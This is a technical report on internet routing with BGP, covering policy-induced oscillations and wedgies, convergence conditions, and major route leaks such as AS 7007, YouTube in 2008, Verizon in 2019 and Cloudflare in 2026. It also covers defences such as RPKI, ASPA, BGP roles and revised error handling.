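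Another version has two backup providers, AS 2 and AS 5, which are peers of each other and customers of AS 3. After the primary link fails and returns, traffic may keep arriving through AS 2. If AS 1 resets its connection to AS 2, the traffic moves to AS 5. If it then resets the connection to AS 5, the traffic can move back. AS 1 has to take both connections down at the same time, but only one carries the misplaced traffic at any given moment, so an operator who looked only at where the traffic was going would have no reason to reset the other. Griffin adds that someone would have to persuade AS 5 to accept a reset of a connection that appears unrelated to the problem.

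The same pattern can occur under a single owner, as Griffin showed with the regional networks of one multinational company. An attacker could also exploit it by briefly interrupting a connection, which might raise costs and slow traffic long after the connection returned.

In all these wedgies, the routers comply with the specification and follow their owners' policies as configured, and every announcement obeys the export rule. AS 1 does not get the result it wanted, even though its configuration has no errors. Griffin and Huston say that such outcomes "do not represent misconfiguration in the standard sense".

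### Why ordinary business keeps routing stable

If policies can conflict so easily, why does the internet mostly work? Gao and Rexford's answer is that commercial interests rule out most of the dangerous combinations. They proved that BGP converges if three conditions hold:

- Every network obeys the export rule, passing routes from peers and providers only to customers.
- Every network ranks routes from customers above routes from peers and providers.
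- No network is its own indirect provider, so the customer–provider relations form a hierarchy without cycles.

The proof shows in two passes that every network settles. The first pass goes up the hierarchy from the network that owns the prefix, reaching each network after all of its customers have settled. If any customer offers a route, the network selects the best one and keeps it, since no route from a peer or provider can outrank it. The second pass goes down the hierarchy and covers the networks that have no customer route. By the time it reaches each one, its providers have settled, and its peers can offer it only customer routes, which were settled in the first pass. Real routers do not update in this order, but as long as each keeps processing its messages, they settle one after another in the same way. The argument still holds when networks or links are removed, so routing also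 settles after failures.

Under these conditions, operators can rank their customer routes in any order, and do the same with their other routes. They also have a financial reason to comply, since customer routes bring in revenue. No network needs to reveal its rankings. The third condition, however, concerns the whole hierarchy, so no network can verify it alone.

The conditions also explain the failures described above. In the three-network ring, with the origin as a customer of all three, each network ranks a peer's route above a customer's. In the wedgie, AS 2 ranks a customer's route below a provider's because the customer asked it to. Gao and Rexford had anticipated the problem with backups. They proved that routing remains stable if every network ranks routes containing a backup link below all others, but noted that this requires cooperation, since a distant network cannot identify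 which routes contain one. Griffin gave similar advice in 2018. If AS 2 translated AS 1's request into a similar request to AS 3, AS 3 would return to 3-4-1 as soon as the primary link recovered, and the intended outcome would be the only stable one. In general, a route should never become more preferred as it passes through another network's policy. According to *Formally Verified Convergence of Policy-Rich DBF Routing Protocols* (2021), nobody knows how to build this principle into BGP without taking away networks' ability to hide commercially sensitive information from each other.

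Feamster and colleagues object that the conditions can be too strict for real contracts. In 2001 the provider AboveNet lost its direct connection to another provider, PSINet, and bought a route to PSINet's customers from a third, Verio, which was already a peer of PSINet. To sell this service, Verio had to treat AboveNet as a customer, and the ranking condition would then have required Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes for other destinations too. Gao and Rexford allow two networks to have different relations for different prefixes, which weakens this objection. Feamster and colleagues make a more serious point with a theorem that if every network may rank and filter routes as it likes, guaranteeing stability essentially requires all of them to rank routes by length. BGP gives networks that freedom, so its stability depends on their not using all of it.

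Most networks seem to use it sparingly. *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (2021) reports that many networks do not always follow the Gao–Rexford conditions, but that most of the exceptions have simple explanations. Some involve networks in the same organisation that carry each other's traffic, and others involve providers that serve a neighbour only in part.

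False announcements can upset this balance, since a route that does not exist can complete a dispute wheel. In *Network-Destabilizing Attacks*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2012) construct an example in which three networks are stable until a neighbour announces a link to the destination that it does not have, and then oscillate for ever. However, the researchers knew of no case in which a false announcement had accidentally caused an oscillation. They begin their explanation by observing that in almost every known error or attack, the network at fault keeps announcing the same false route. They call this a *fixed-route attack*, whether or not anyone intended harm.

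They then prove that if all other networks follow the commercial rules, routing still converges, regardless of how many networks announce fixed false routes or where those networks are. It takes at most 2*X* + 1 rounds, where *X* is the depth of the customer–provider hierarchy and a round is long enough for every network to receive announcements from each neighbour and update its own choice. Customer routes settle within *X* rounds, peer routes within one more, and provider routes within another *X*. For a hierarchy about five levels deep, the limit is about 11 rounds. This works because a false route that never changes acts like a second destination, so the other networks can still settle on stable routes. But the result guarantees only that routes stop changing, and traffic may still go to the wrong place. It also does not cover a network that keeps changing its false announcements.

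### Evidence from live networks

The clearest evidence of endless oscillation comes from inside single autonomous systems. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (RFC 3345; McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) documented a problem operators were encountering in practice. In the same month, *Route Oscillations in I-BGP with Route Reflection* (Basu, Ong and colleagues, 2002) traced the first report to a notice from the router manufacturer Cisco, some of whose customers had reported an "Endless BGP Convergence Problem".

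The problem involves the multi-exit discriminator (MED) and the *route reflector*. The MED is a number that a neighbouring network sets to show which of several links it prefers to receive traffic on. Routers prefer lower MEDs but compare them only between routes from the same neighbouring network. A route reflector is a router that collects routes from others in the same AS and passes on only its best one, so that every router doesn't have to be connected to every other.

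In an example from McPherson and colleagues, route reflectors X and Y belong to the same AS. Route A comes from one neighbour, and routes B and C come from another. C has a lower MED than B. X receives A and B directly, and Y receives C. From X, the internal distances are 5 for A, 4 for B and 13 for C. From Y, they are 6 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C.

1. X selects B, which is nearer than A, and announces it to Y.
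2. Y selects C over B because of its lower MED, and announces it to X.
3. At X, C eliminates B on MED, and A then beats C on distance. X selects A and announces it to Y in place of B.
4. Y selects A, which is nearer than C, and withdraws C.
5. Without C, X selects B again, and the cycle starts over.

X prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. The ordering is circular, like that of the three sequence numbers in the ARPANET. Every router follows the specification and its configuration, and this time all the routers have the same owner. The owner can stop the oscillation by setting the distances between groups of routers much higher than those within them, so that Y keeps choosing C. More generally, reflectors can announce additional routes, so that C stays available to X. Basu and colleagues proved that one version of this approach always converges. *Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation*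 (Walton, Retana and colleagues, 2016) made the approach a proposed internet standard 14 years after the problem was documented.

Evidence of endless oscillation between separate networks is much weaker. Varadhan and colleagues knew of no live case in 1996 and suggested that the commercial internet was still too young for complicated policies. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the observed instability. *On incremental deployability* (2018) states that such oscillations have occurred in practice, but that common routing policies keep the system mostly stable. A large, lasting oscillation would be hard to miss because it would produce a constant stream of BGP messages, but operators might mistake a small one for a faulty link.

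Wedgies are harder to count because they produce no continuing stream of messages and usually no outage. Packets still arrive, over a link that may be slower or more expensive, and an operator who does not check which link they use may never notice. Griffin and Huston's examples are constructed, and neither their document nor Griffin's talk names a live incident.

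## False routes passed on by networks that trusted them

Oscillations and wedgies can arise even when every announcement is accurate. Most well-known routing failures began when a network announced a route that was false or that it should not have announced, and they grew because other networks accepted the route and passed it on. In such cases, BGP routers usually settle quickly, but on routes that lead to the wrong place.

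### AS 7007

On 25 April 1997, a router at MAI Network Services, a US internet provider, announced itself as the best route to much of the internet. The router, which used the number AS 7007, connected the large carrier Sprint to one of MAI's customers, also an internet provider. The main account is Bono (1997), *7007 Explanation and Apology*, a message that MAI's director of network services sent the next day to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators Group (NANOG).

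| Eastern time | Event in Bono's account |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | The customer sends the router about 23,000 routes. The router turns them into more than 73,000 false ones. |
| 11:45 | An alarm goes off at MAI because a routing table has passed 45,000 lines. Staff close the BGP connection to Sprint and call Sprint. |
| 12:00 | Other providers keep calling to complain, so staff restart the router. It now announces routes normally, and they add filters. |
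| 12:15 | The false routes are still arriving from other networks. Staff unplug everything. |
| 12:25 | Sprint calls to say that it still sees the routes and is about to shut down the line. The router has no power. |
| 14:14 | Sprint's staff tell MAI that they cannot clear the routes from their tables. |
| About 19:00 | The last routes that Bono knows of disappear from a network on the West Coast. |

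MAI had no filter listing the routes its customer was allowed to announce, which Bono called "our error". It rejected routes whose path contained one of its own numbers, but the customer had obtained these routes from another network at an exchange point in Washington, so their paths did not contain those numbers.

The router then split the routes into smaller prefixes and erased their AS paths, presenting AS 7007 as the origin of them all. Nobody had configured it to do either. The splitting mattered most, because routers prefer the most specific route to an address (longest-prefix matching). When a false route and a genuine one covered the same prefix, the false one often won because its path was now so short. Erasing the path also defeated the loop check, so networks could accept false routes to their own addresses. In NANOG's *7007* (1997), Avi Freedman of the provider Net Access reported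 that the false routes had overridden one customer's routes inside the customer's own network, because they were more specific than its internal /23s.

Nobody established why the router did this. MAI suspected a bug in the software from Bay, the router's manufacturer. According to a 2009 recollection in NANOG's *Great outage of 1997*, the routes had passed through RIP, an old protocol for routing inside a network. That would explain both changes, since RIP carries no AS paths and its first version supported only a few fixed prefix sizes. But Bono, who had the router at hand, wrote the next day insisting that it was running no internal routing protocol.

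Sprint accepted the routes and announced them to other large carriers. An operator's routing table posted to NANOG shows them arriving through UUNET and MCI, with paths ending in Sprint's two AS numbers and 7007. Borchers (1997), in *routes to hit 50,000 soon*, described Sprint as "the best-path to everywhere". According to the RISKS Digest (1997), internet providers lost contact with nearly all the US backbone operators, some for up to three hours.

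### Why the routes outlived their source

Once MAI had closed the connection to Sprint, withdrawals should have removed the false routes everywhere soon after 11:45. Hannan (1997), in *seeing the trees in the forest of confusion*, wrote that operators isolated the source within an hour but the routes kept spreading for more than two hours afterwards. Hannan thought this continued spread was the interesting problem and that nobody was paying attention to it.

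The most likely cause is faulty software in other networks' routers. In *Routing problems at sprintnap*, posted in June 1997, Partan (1997) blamed old Cisco code and said that some of the bad routes had lasted at least 24 hours. Cisco had fixed the fault by then, but some operators had not upgraded. According to the 2009 recollection, the cause was test software at Sprint, which is compatible with Partan's explanation. Donelan (1997) recalled an earlier case in which a Sprint router kept advertising another provider's mistaken routes for two days after that provider corrected them. Two days before the AS 7007 incident, Junkins (1997) saw routes being withdrawn slowly after a customer announced parts of its provider's address blocks through a second provider that did not filter.

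One stuck router could undo repairs elsewhere. Freedman's staff kept resetting their connections to clear the routes, but Sprint, UUNET and MCI still held them and sent them back. Restarted ARPANET nodes had likewise picked up the circulating updates from their neighbours.

The repeated resets also did harm because they made the false routes change often, and many routers applied damping, which suppresses a route that changes too often. Freedman explained that when a router had suppressed all the specific routes to a destination, it dropped the packets instead of falling back on the broader, genuine route. Net Access had to announce smaller prefixes for some of its customers to restore their connections.

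### Who broke a rule in 1997

MAI's customer broke the export norm by sending MAI a table learned from another network, and MAI broke the filtering norm by accepting it. MAI's router then violated its owner's policy. If Bono was right that no configuration explained the result, the router also violated the specification. Sprint neglected to filter a customer's routes. Routers that kept announcing withdrawn routes violated the specification. UUNET and MCI mostly relayed routes from a trusted peer. They could hardly have checked those routes against a list, because a carrier of Sprint's size legitimately announced tens of thousands of them.

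Because the paths had been erased, other operators could see AS 7007 but not the customer behind it. Sprint's first information identified AS 7007 as a different organisation, the Florida Internet Exchange. Some operators on the list blocked every route from AS 7007 and demanded an apology. Kruckenberg (1997) proposed billing it for everyone's lost time, which came to about $2,000 at Kruckenberg's own company, and argued that the lack of intent did not affect liability. Corbato (1997) instead asked why the provider next to AS 7007 had not filtered its routes.

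### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom (AS 17557) carried out a national order to block YouTube. A network can block a site by creating a more specific route to its addresses that leads nowhere. The company's routers also announced this route abroad. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* (2008), a reconstruction by the regional address registry for Europe and the Middle East, gives the sequence in UTC:

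- Before the incident, YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses that included all three addresses of youtube.com.
- At 18:47, Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of that block containing the three addresses. Its provider PCCW Global passed the route on. Within two minutes it had spread as far as it ever would among the networks that send data to RIPE NCC's route collectors.
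- At 20:07, YouTube announced the same /24. Networks now had two routes to the same prefix and chose by their usual criteria, such as path length, so Pakistan Telecom still received some of the traffic.
- At 20:18, YouTube announced the two halves of the /24 separately. Any router that accepted these /25s would prefer them.
- At 21:01, PCCW withdrew the false route.

Other networks' filters hindered YouTube's defence. The /25s reached only 21 of the networks feeding the collectors, compared with 105 for the /24, probably because many operators refuse prefixes smaller than a /24. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, observed that YouTube's own providers also seemed to have rejected its new /24, because their filters listed the exact prefixes they expected from YouTube. These filters delayed the correction, although a similar filter at PCCW would have stopped the false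 route.

All the routers complied with the specification. Pakistan Telecom followed its government's order, but announcing someone else's prefix abroad broke community norms, and blocking a site at home did not require it. PCCW broke the filtering norm. The other networks relayed a well-formed route and had no reliable way at the time to look up who was entitled to announce the prefix.

### The Verizon leak of 2019

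The false routes of 24 June 2019 came from a product working as designed. DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, used a *BGP optimiser* made by Noction. The optimiser splits prefixes learned from other networks into smaller ones, so that an operator can send traffic for different parts of an address block over different links. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* gives the example of 104.20.0.0/20, which the optimiser split into 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21. Cloudflare had never announced either half, and neither was meant to leave DQE's network.

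DQE (AS 33154) announced the invented routes to a customer, the steel company Allegheny Technologies (AS 396531). Allegheny passed them to its other provider, Verizon (AS 701), which passed them to the rest of the internet. A typical path at Verizon's neighbours was 701-396531-33154-3356-13335, from Verizon through Allegheny, DQE and the carrier Level 3 to Cloudflare. *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019) used archived BGP messages to time the leak of Cloudflare's prefixes at 10:34 to 12:39 UTC. The leak affected about 2,400 networks. The Register's *BGP super-blunder* put it at more than 20,000 prefixes, or roughly 2% of the internet. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic.

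The export rule allowed DQE to announce the routes to Allegheny, because a provider may announce any route to a customer. But DQE broke a norm by letting invented prefixes out of its network. It could have tagged them with a standard label, NO_EXPORT, which forbids the receiving network to pass a route on. Allegheny broke the export rule, and Verizon failed to filter its customer's routes. Snijders (2019), in *CloudFlare issues*, suspected that Allegheny had just activated a new line to Verizon without a policy to keep its two providers' routes apart, and called the result a "cascading catastrophic failure".

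Telia, NTT and AT&T escaped most of the damage. They reject any route that one of the largest carriers sends them if another of the largest carriers appears further along the path. The largest carriers all connect to each other directly, so such a route is almost certainly a leak.

The companies gave different accounts of who was responsible. Cloudflare attributed Verizon's missing filters to "sloppiness or laziness". DQE told The Register that a third-party provider had been propagating routes from a shared customer. Verizon mentioned only a disruption for some of its own home internet customers. A poster on the NANOG mailing list (2019) agreed that Verizon was culpable, but wanted a harder line on the optimiser and the steel company as well. After Cloudflare reached it by phone, DQE fixed the problem by no longer sending the routes to Allegheny. More than eight hours after the leak began,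 Verizon had still not answered Cloudflare.

### Checks on prefixes and origins

The oldest check is a *prefix filter*, a list of the prefixes that a neighbour may announce. Operators can build the list from internet routing registries, public databases in which networks record their prefixes and customers. The filter's accuracy depends on these records. Levy found no registry entry under DQE's or Allegheny's number, but found a list of DQE's customers by tracing the owner of a related record. Cloudflare was not on the list, so a filter built from it would have stopped the leak.

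A *prefix limit* is a cruder defence that makes the router close the connection when a neighbour announces more than a set number of prefixes. The limit needs no records and would have stopped the leaks of 1997 and 2019, but it also cuts off the neighbour's legitimate routes and could not have caught Pakistan Telecom's single prefix.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) replaces unverified registry entries with signed ones. The holder of an address block publishes a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names a prefix, the AS that may originate it and the longest prefix length allowed. A router that performs *route origin validation* sorts each route it receives into one of three classes:

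- *Valid:* a ROA covers the prefix, the last AS in the path matches, and the prefix is no longer than the ROA allows.
- *Invalid:* at least one ROA covers the prefix, but none matches.
- *Not found:* no ROA covers the prefix.

Operators who use origin validation reject invalid routes and accept those classed as valid or not found. In 2019, Cloudflare's ROA for 104.26.0.0/20 allowed no prefix longer than /20. The leaked route for 104.26.0.0/21 had the right origin, AS 13335, but was invalid because its prefix was too long. AT&T was already rejecting invalid routes from its peers. If DQE had leaked the original /20, the route would have passed origin validation.

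IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) found that 70.3% of announced prefixes were valid under RPKI in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. In each of the previous two years, the share had grown by only three or four percentage points. Much of the rise came from China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes went from 3.7% to 83.0%.

These figures count published records, which have no effect unless other networks check them. The same data suggest that many do. A typical valid prefix was visible from 596 of the routers that feed public route collectors, and a typical invalid one from only two. Some of the invalid routes are probably internal and would not have travelled far anyway, which exaggerates the gap, but a gap this large would be hard to explain if few networks filtered out invalid routes.

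### Checks on the path

*Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (ASPA) is meant to catch leaked routes whose origin is genuine. It adds to RPKI a second kind of signed record, in which a network lists its providers. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a router uses these records to test whether a path obeys the valley-free rule.

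Suppose that, in the four-network example from the beginning of the report, AS 1 and AS 4 are each a customer of both AS 2 and AS 3, and that AS 2 and AS 3 are peers with no providers. AS 4 owns the prefix but does not announce it to AS 3. The link between AS 2 and AS 3 fails, and AS 1 leaks the route 1-2-4 to AS 3.

Origin validation passes the route. AS 4's ROA covers the prefix, the length is right and the path ends in 4.

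ASPA rejects it. Because the route comes from a customer, AS 3 expects the path to climb from customer to provider at every step, and it checks the steps starting from the origin:

| Step | Record consulted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From AS 4 to AS 2 | AS 4 lists AS 2 and AS 3 as its providers | The path climbs |
| From AS 2 to AS 1 | AS 2 declares that it has no providers | The path does not climb |

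The climb covers only two of the three networks in the path, so the route is invalid.

If AS 3 does not perform the check, its other customers still can. Suppose AS 3 passes the leak down to another customer, AS 5, which receives the path 3-1-2-4. A route from a provider may climb and then descend, so AS 5 checks from both ends. The climb from the origin covers AS 4 and AS 2. The descent, traced back from AS 5, covers only AS 3, because AS 3's record does not list AS 1 as a provider. Neither part covers AS 1, which shows that the route went through a valley.

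The result depends on AS 2's record, even though AS 2 neither leaked the route nor received the leak. Without that record, AS 3 would classify the route as unknown, and the draft recommends treating unknown routes like valid ones. In this example, rejecting the leaked route also cuts AS 3 off from the prefix until the link recovers, because AS 3 has no other route.

ASPA has a gap that more records would not close. Zhang and Herdes explain in *ASPA* that a provider can send its customer a path with an invented peering link. The customer cannot detect this because the records list only providers, not peers.

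*BGP roles* (RFC 9234), the optional 2022 extension, can stop a leak at the router that would cause it. Once AS 1 and AS 2 have declared their roles, every route that AS 2 sends to AS 1 gets the Only-to-Customer mark. AS 1's router adds the mark if AS 2's router did not. AS 1's router will not send a marked route to AS 3, even if its operators have forgotten the export filter. If a marked route gets out anyway, AS 3's router can detect the leak, because a marked route should not come from a customer. Networks don't have to publish any records, but the mark is unsigned, so a dishonest network can remove it.

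The checks cover different failures. The table assumes that the networks had published accurate records and that the routers named were checking them.

| Check | AS 7007, 1997 | Pakistan Telecom, 2008 | Verizon, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix filter | Stops the routes at MAI or Sprint | Stops the route at PCCW | Stops the routes at Verizon |
| Origin validation | Passes them at MAI, rejects them at Sprint | Rejects the route | Rejects the invented prefixes |
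| ASPA | Rejects them at MAI, passes them at Sprint | Passes the route | Rejects them at Verizon |
| Only-to-Customer | Stops them at MAI's customer | Passes the route | Stops them at Allegheny |

The results for AS 7007 reverse partway because the router changed the routes. The routes at first had true origins and an improper path, but the change gave them false origins and a normal-looking path from AS 7007 to its provider, Sprint.

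Few networks use the two path checks. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted ASPA records from 4,136 networks on 16 November 2026, about 5% of all autonomous systems. About 90 records had been added in the previous week. The count is a poor measure of protection, because a large carrier's record can affect most of the internet's routes, while an unused network's record affects none. Six of the 15 networks that others most often list as a provider publish a record, including Cogent and Arelion. The other nine do not, including Hurricane Electric and Lumen, which now runs Level 3's network. In the Verizon leak, a record from either Level 3 or DQE would have exposed the improper path.

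ASPA is not yet a finished standard. The 2026 version by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues had the working group's consensus by August, and Zhang was still citing a draft in November. The Only-to-Customer mark is still rare, but Richard (2024) quotes an announcement by Snijders that two internet exchanges, in Calgary and France, already reject routes that arrive with it.

### Why filtering took decades

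Operators knew in 1997 that filtering customers would have prevented the AS 7007 incident. Routing registries had existed for about two years by then, yet 22 years later one of the largest US carriers accepted thousands of other networks' prefixes from a steel company. Filtering remained incomplete mainly because a network pays the full cost of its own filters but receives only part of the benefit. If a filter costs *c*, saves its owner *b* and saves everyone else *B*, the owner has a financial reason to install it only if *b* > *c*, although the internet gains whenever *b* + *B* > *c*.

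Thibaudeau (1997), an engineer at Teleglobe Canada, pointed out that other networks would remain in trouble unless Sprint filtered the routes at the source or shut down the line. Any network could protect its own routers by rejecting paths that contained 7007, but its traffic might still pass through a network that had not done so. Only Sprint could solve the problem for everyone, and it was experiencing a fraction of the disruption.

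Cloudflare argued in 2019 that cost was not the obstacle, because limits and filters would have cost Verizon nothing. Verizon did already have the equipment, but staff have to keep filter lists up to date for every customer, and a stale list blocks legitimate routes, as YouTube seems to have found in 2008. The blocked customer then complains to the provider that filters, while the victims of a leak may have no contract with the provider that let it through. Still, *b* is not zero, because Verizon's own users suffered in the 2019 leak, while AT&T's traffic looked normal that day.

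A signed record such as a ROA protects its publisher only to the extent that other networks check it, and checking achieves little until many networks have published. Early adopters therefore waited years for their work to bring much benefit. The Internet Engineering Task Force began work on RPKI in 2006, and the registries issued the first certificates in 2011. Even now a network loses little or no reach by not publishing, since IPinfo found that prefixes without a ROA were visible from 595 routers, practically the same as valid ones. Publishing can also reduce a network's reach if its ROAs do not match its routes. The Italian operator WIND TRE announces 34 routes that conflict with its own ROAs, some because they are too specific and others because they come from the wrong one of its two networks. None is visible from more than 77 routers.

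ASPA has the same problem, and mistakes are more serious because a network that forgets to list a provider could lose traffic once others enforce the records. Publishing a correct record takes little work, though. Zhang and Herdes describe it as filling in a form with the AS numbers of one's providers.

Operators have tried to change these incentives through reputation. Participants in Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary programme, commit to filtering, blocking packets with forged source addresses, coordinating with other operators and helping others to validate routes. The Register pointed out that Verizon was not a member at the time of the 2019 leak. MANRS can shame an operator or make it a less attractive partner, but it has no power over those that don't join. Governments have mostly left routing security to operators, but in June 2024 the US Federal Communications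 Commission proposed requiring broadband providers to plan how to secure their routes, with the nine largest reporting on their progress.

### Cloudflare's leak of January 2026

Cloudflare, which had campaigned for routing security for years, caused a route leak on 22 January 2026. MANRS named Cloudflare as a participant when it republished Zhang and Herdes's article that year. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) includes the faulty configuration and a timeline.

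Cloudflare had been sending some traffic for its data centre in Bogotá through Miami. After an upgrade this was no longer necessary, so engineers changed the code that generates router configurations to stop announcing Bogotá's prefixes from Miami. The export policies for Cloudflare's providers and peers contained a rule that accepted a route if it met two conditions:

1. The prefix was on the list for Bogotá.
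2. The route was of the type "internal".

The automation deleted the first condition and left the second. The edit looked like a restriction because it only removed lines, but the rule now accepted every internal route. The router was made by Juniper, whose software treats any route learned from another router in the same AS as "internal", even if that other router learned it from an outside network. The Miami router therefore announced routes from Cloudflare's peers to its providers and other peers.

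The automation ran at 20:25 UTC. Staff began investigating at 20:40 and reversed the change by hand at 20:50. The leak affected only IPv6, the newer of the two internet address systems. Traffic for other networks flowed into Miami and congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta. Firewall filters on the router accepted only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers, and discarded up to 12 gigabits per second of other traffic.

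The router followed the specification and applied its configuration exactly, and the automation made the edit it was programmed to make. No person had written the final rule, and the result broke both the export norm and Cloudflare's own policy. Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers, accepted prefixes belonging to Meta and passed them on. A filter that accepted only prefixes belonging to Cloudflare and its customers would have prevented this.

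Several defences from earlier incidents could not have helped. The leaked routes kept Meta's genuine prefixes and origin, so origin validation could not reject them. In 2019, Snijders had recommended routers that announce nothing until an operator writes an export policy, but here a policy existed and was too permissive. The rule that protected Telia, NTT and AT&T checks for paths in which two of the largest carriers appear in the wrong places, and the path from Lumen through Cloudflare to Meta contained only one.

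ASPA could have caught the leak at Lumen. Lumen received the path 13335-32934, which is Cloudflare followed by Meta. If Meta had published a record of its providers, the route would have been invalid because the record would not have listed Cloudflare. A record from Cloudflare would have made no difference, because the check at Lumen does not use it.

Cloudflare plans to make its export policies explicitly reject routes tagged as coming from a peer or provider, and to have software check for empty or faulty rules before a change goes live. It also began testing manufacturers' support for BGP roles, which Herdes and Strickx call the only protection against a network's own leaks that does not depend on its routing policy. With roles in place, the Miami router would have refused to send Meta's routes to Lumen even under the faulty rule. Mistakes in routing policies remain common at other networks.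 In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes suspects they caused eleven leaks by the Venezuelan provider CANTV in the weeks before Cloudflare's leak.

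## Malformed messages and the rule to reset the connection

In the BGP incidents described so far, the messages were well formed, even when the routes in them were false. When a message is malformed, two BGP rules, each reasonable on its own, can lead networks that do not check the message to pass it on, and then lead a distant router to disconnect from a neighbour that only forwarded it.

### Passing on and disconnecting

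An announcement uses *attributes*, labelled fields such as the AS path, to describe a route. Every router must recognise a few of them. The others are optional, and a flag marks each as transitive or non-transitive. Under RFC 4271, as Rekhter and colleagues wrote it in 2006, a router ignores a non-transitive attribute it does not recognise. It should accept a route with an unrecognised transitive attribute, and must include the attribute if it announces the route to others.

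This rule lets some networks adopt a new feature before others have upgraded. In *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, Romijn calls it key to introducing longer AS numbers.

Under the second rule, a router that finds an error in an announcement must, with few exceptions, send its neighbour an error notification and close the connection. It then discards every route it learned from that neighbour, selects replacements where it can, and announces the changes to its other neighbours. If the neighbour is a large provider, an error in one attribute of one route can remove about a million routes.

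The response is drastic because BGP routers send only changes to their routes. A router that skipped an unreadable message might go on using a route that its neighbour had just replaced. Closing the connection and exchanging all routes again puts the two routers back in agreement. If the neighbour caused the error, closing the connection also isolates the faulty machine.

Often, though, the neighbour did not cause it. Suppose that networks A, B, C and D form a chain:

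1. A announces a route to B with a malformed optional transitive attribute.
2. B's router does not recognise the attribute, so it passes the route and the attribute on to C and its other neighbours.
3. C's router does the same, and the route reaches D.
4. D's router recognises the attribute, checks it and finds the error. It closes the connection to C and discards all of C's routes.
5. D's router reconnects. C's router sends all its routes again, including the bad one, and D's router closes the connection again.

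B, C and D have all followed RFC 4271. A and B are still connected, and the error notification went only to C, so A's operators may not know that anything is wrong. The cycle continues until A withdraws the route or someone filters it out. *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) adds that routers that don't check the message may copy it many times before it reaches routers that do, so one fault can close many connections.

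### The experiment of August 2010

Researchers at Duke University were designing a more secure version of BGP that would carry certificates in optional transitive attributes. To test whether this was feasible, they asked RIPE NCC to announce a route with such an attribute. On 27 August 2010 at 08:41 UTC, RIPE NCC announced the prefix 93.175.144.0/24 with a 3,000-byte attribute of a type nobody had used on the internet before. Its staff had checked the researchers' software and sent the announcement through a second copy of their routing program to catch any breach of the protocol. The attribute complied with RFC 4271.

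Some Cisco routers did not recognise the attribute and corrupted it before passing it on. Tenable's *CVE-2010-3035* lists the affected versions as 3.4.0 to 3.9.1 of IOS XR, Cisco's software for large routers. Neighbouring routers detected the corruption and closed their connections. The damage presumably affected the attribute's outer fields, such as its length, which a router must read even when it does not recognise the type.

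RIPE NCC withdrew the route at 09:08, as planned, and learned of the disruption shortly afterwards. Its measurements, as Romijn reports them, were:

- The rate of BGP updates rose to as much as 20 times the normal level.
- At the peak, 1.4% of all prefixes, or almost 4,500, were unstable, meaning that each had more than 100 updates in five minutes. The normal figure is below 0.1%.
- About 0.5% of prefixes, beyond the usual number, became completely unreachable.
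- Most prefixes had returned to normal about 20 minutes after the withdrawal.

The blog post *BGP: time to grow up* (2010) cites a slightly higher estimate from the monitoring company Renesys, that 2% of the internet was affected. Neither figure measures traffic. A commenter on Romijn's article reported that traffic at the London and Amsterdam exchanges fell by 10–20%. A reply put the Amsterdam drop at about 100 gigabits per second, mostly from one operator, and noted that some of this traffic may have taken other routes.

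The Cisco routers broke the specification, since they should have passed the attribute on unchanged. Their neighbours followed it when they reset the connections, which Cisco's security advisory, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Research experiment disrupts Internet, for some*, describes as "per standards defining the operation of BGP". Most commenters on Romijn's article blamed Cisco, but several thought that RIPE NCC should have warned operators. The next month, RIPE NCC changed its procedures to announce such experiments in advance, according to its *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010).

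### Treat-as-withdraw

In August 2015, the Internet Engineering Task Force published Chen and colleagues' revision of the error rule as RFC 7606. It describes four responses to an error, from strongest to weakest:

- *Session reset:* close the connection, as before.
- *Disabling an address family:* keep the connection but ignore all further routes of one kind, such as IPv6 routes.
- *Treat-as-withdraw:* keep the connection and act as if the neighbour had withdrawn the routes in the faulty message.
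- *Attribute discard:* delete the faulty attribute and keep the route. This is allowed only if the attribute has no effect on which routes a router selects or installs.

RFC 7606 generally prefers treat-as-withdraw, which also removes any earlier version of the route. Skipping the message would leave that version in place even though the neighbour may have replaced it. In the chain above, D would lose C's route to one prefix and keep C's routes to the other million.

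The router must still be able to read which prefixes the message concerns. Otherwise, it cannot identify the routes to remove and has to use one of the two stronger responses. *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) proposed a further revision for some of these cases.

Tolerating errors also has drawbacks. The prefixes in the faulty message may become unreachable, or traffic to them may take a worse path. If the message came from another router in the same AS, routers there may hold inconsistent routes, and packets may loop or be lost for a long time. Chen and colleagues call this "lamentable" but expect it to be rare and less harmful than resets.

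Herrin (2023), in *JunOS/FRR/Nokia et al BGP critical issue*, defends the old rule because a closed connection forces an operator to act. Under the new rule, a network might find some of its addresses unreachable because distant routers had trouble with an attribute that another network attached. RFC 7606 requires routers to log the whole faulty message, but the log is held by the network that received the message, and the owner of the prefix may not know whom to ask. The old rule makes faults easier to notice, though the operator it alerts is often just as far from the source. It also cuts off many routes that have nothing wrong with them.

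### Eight years later

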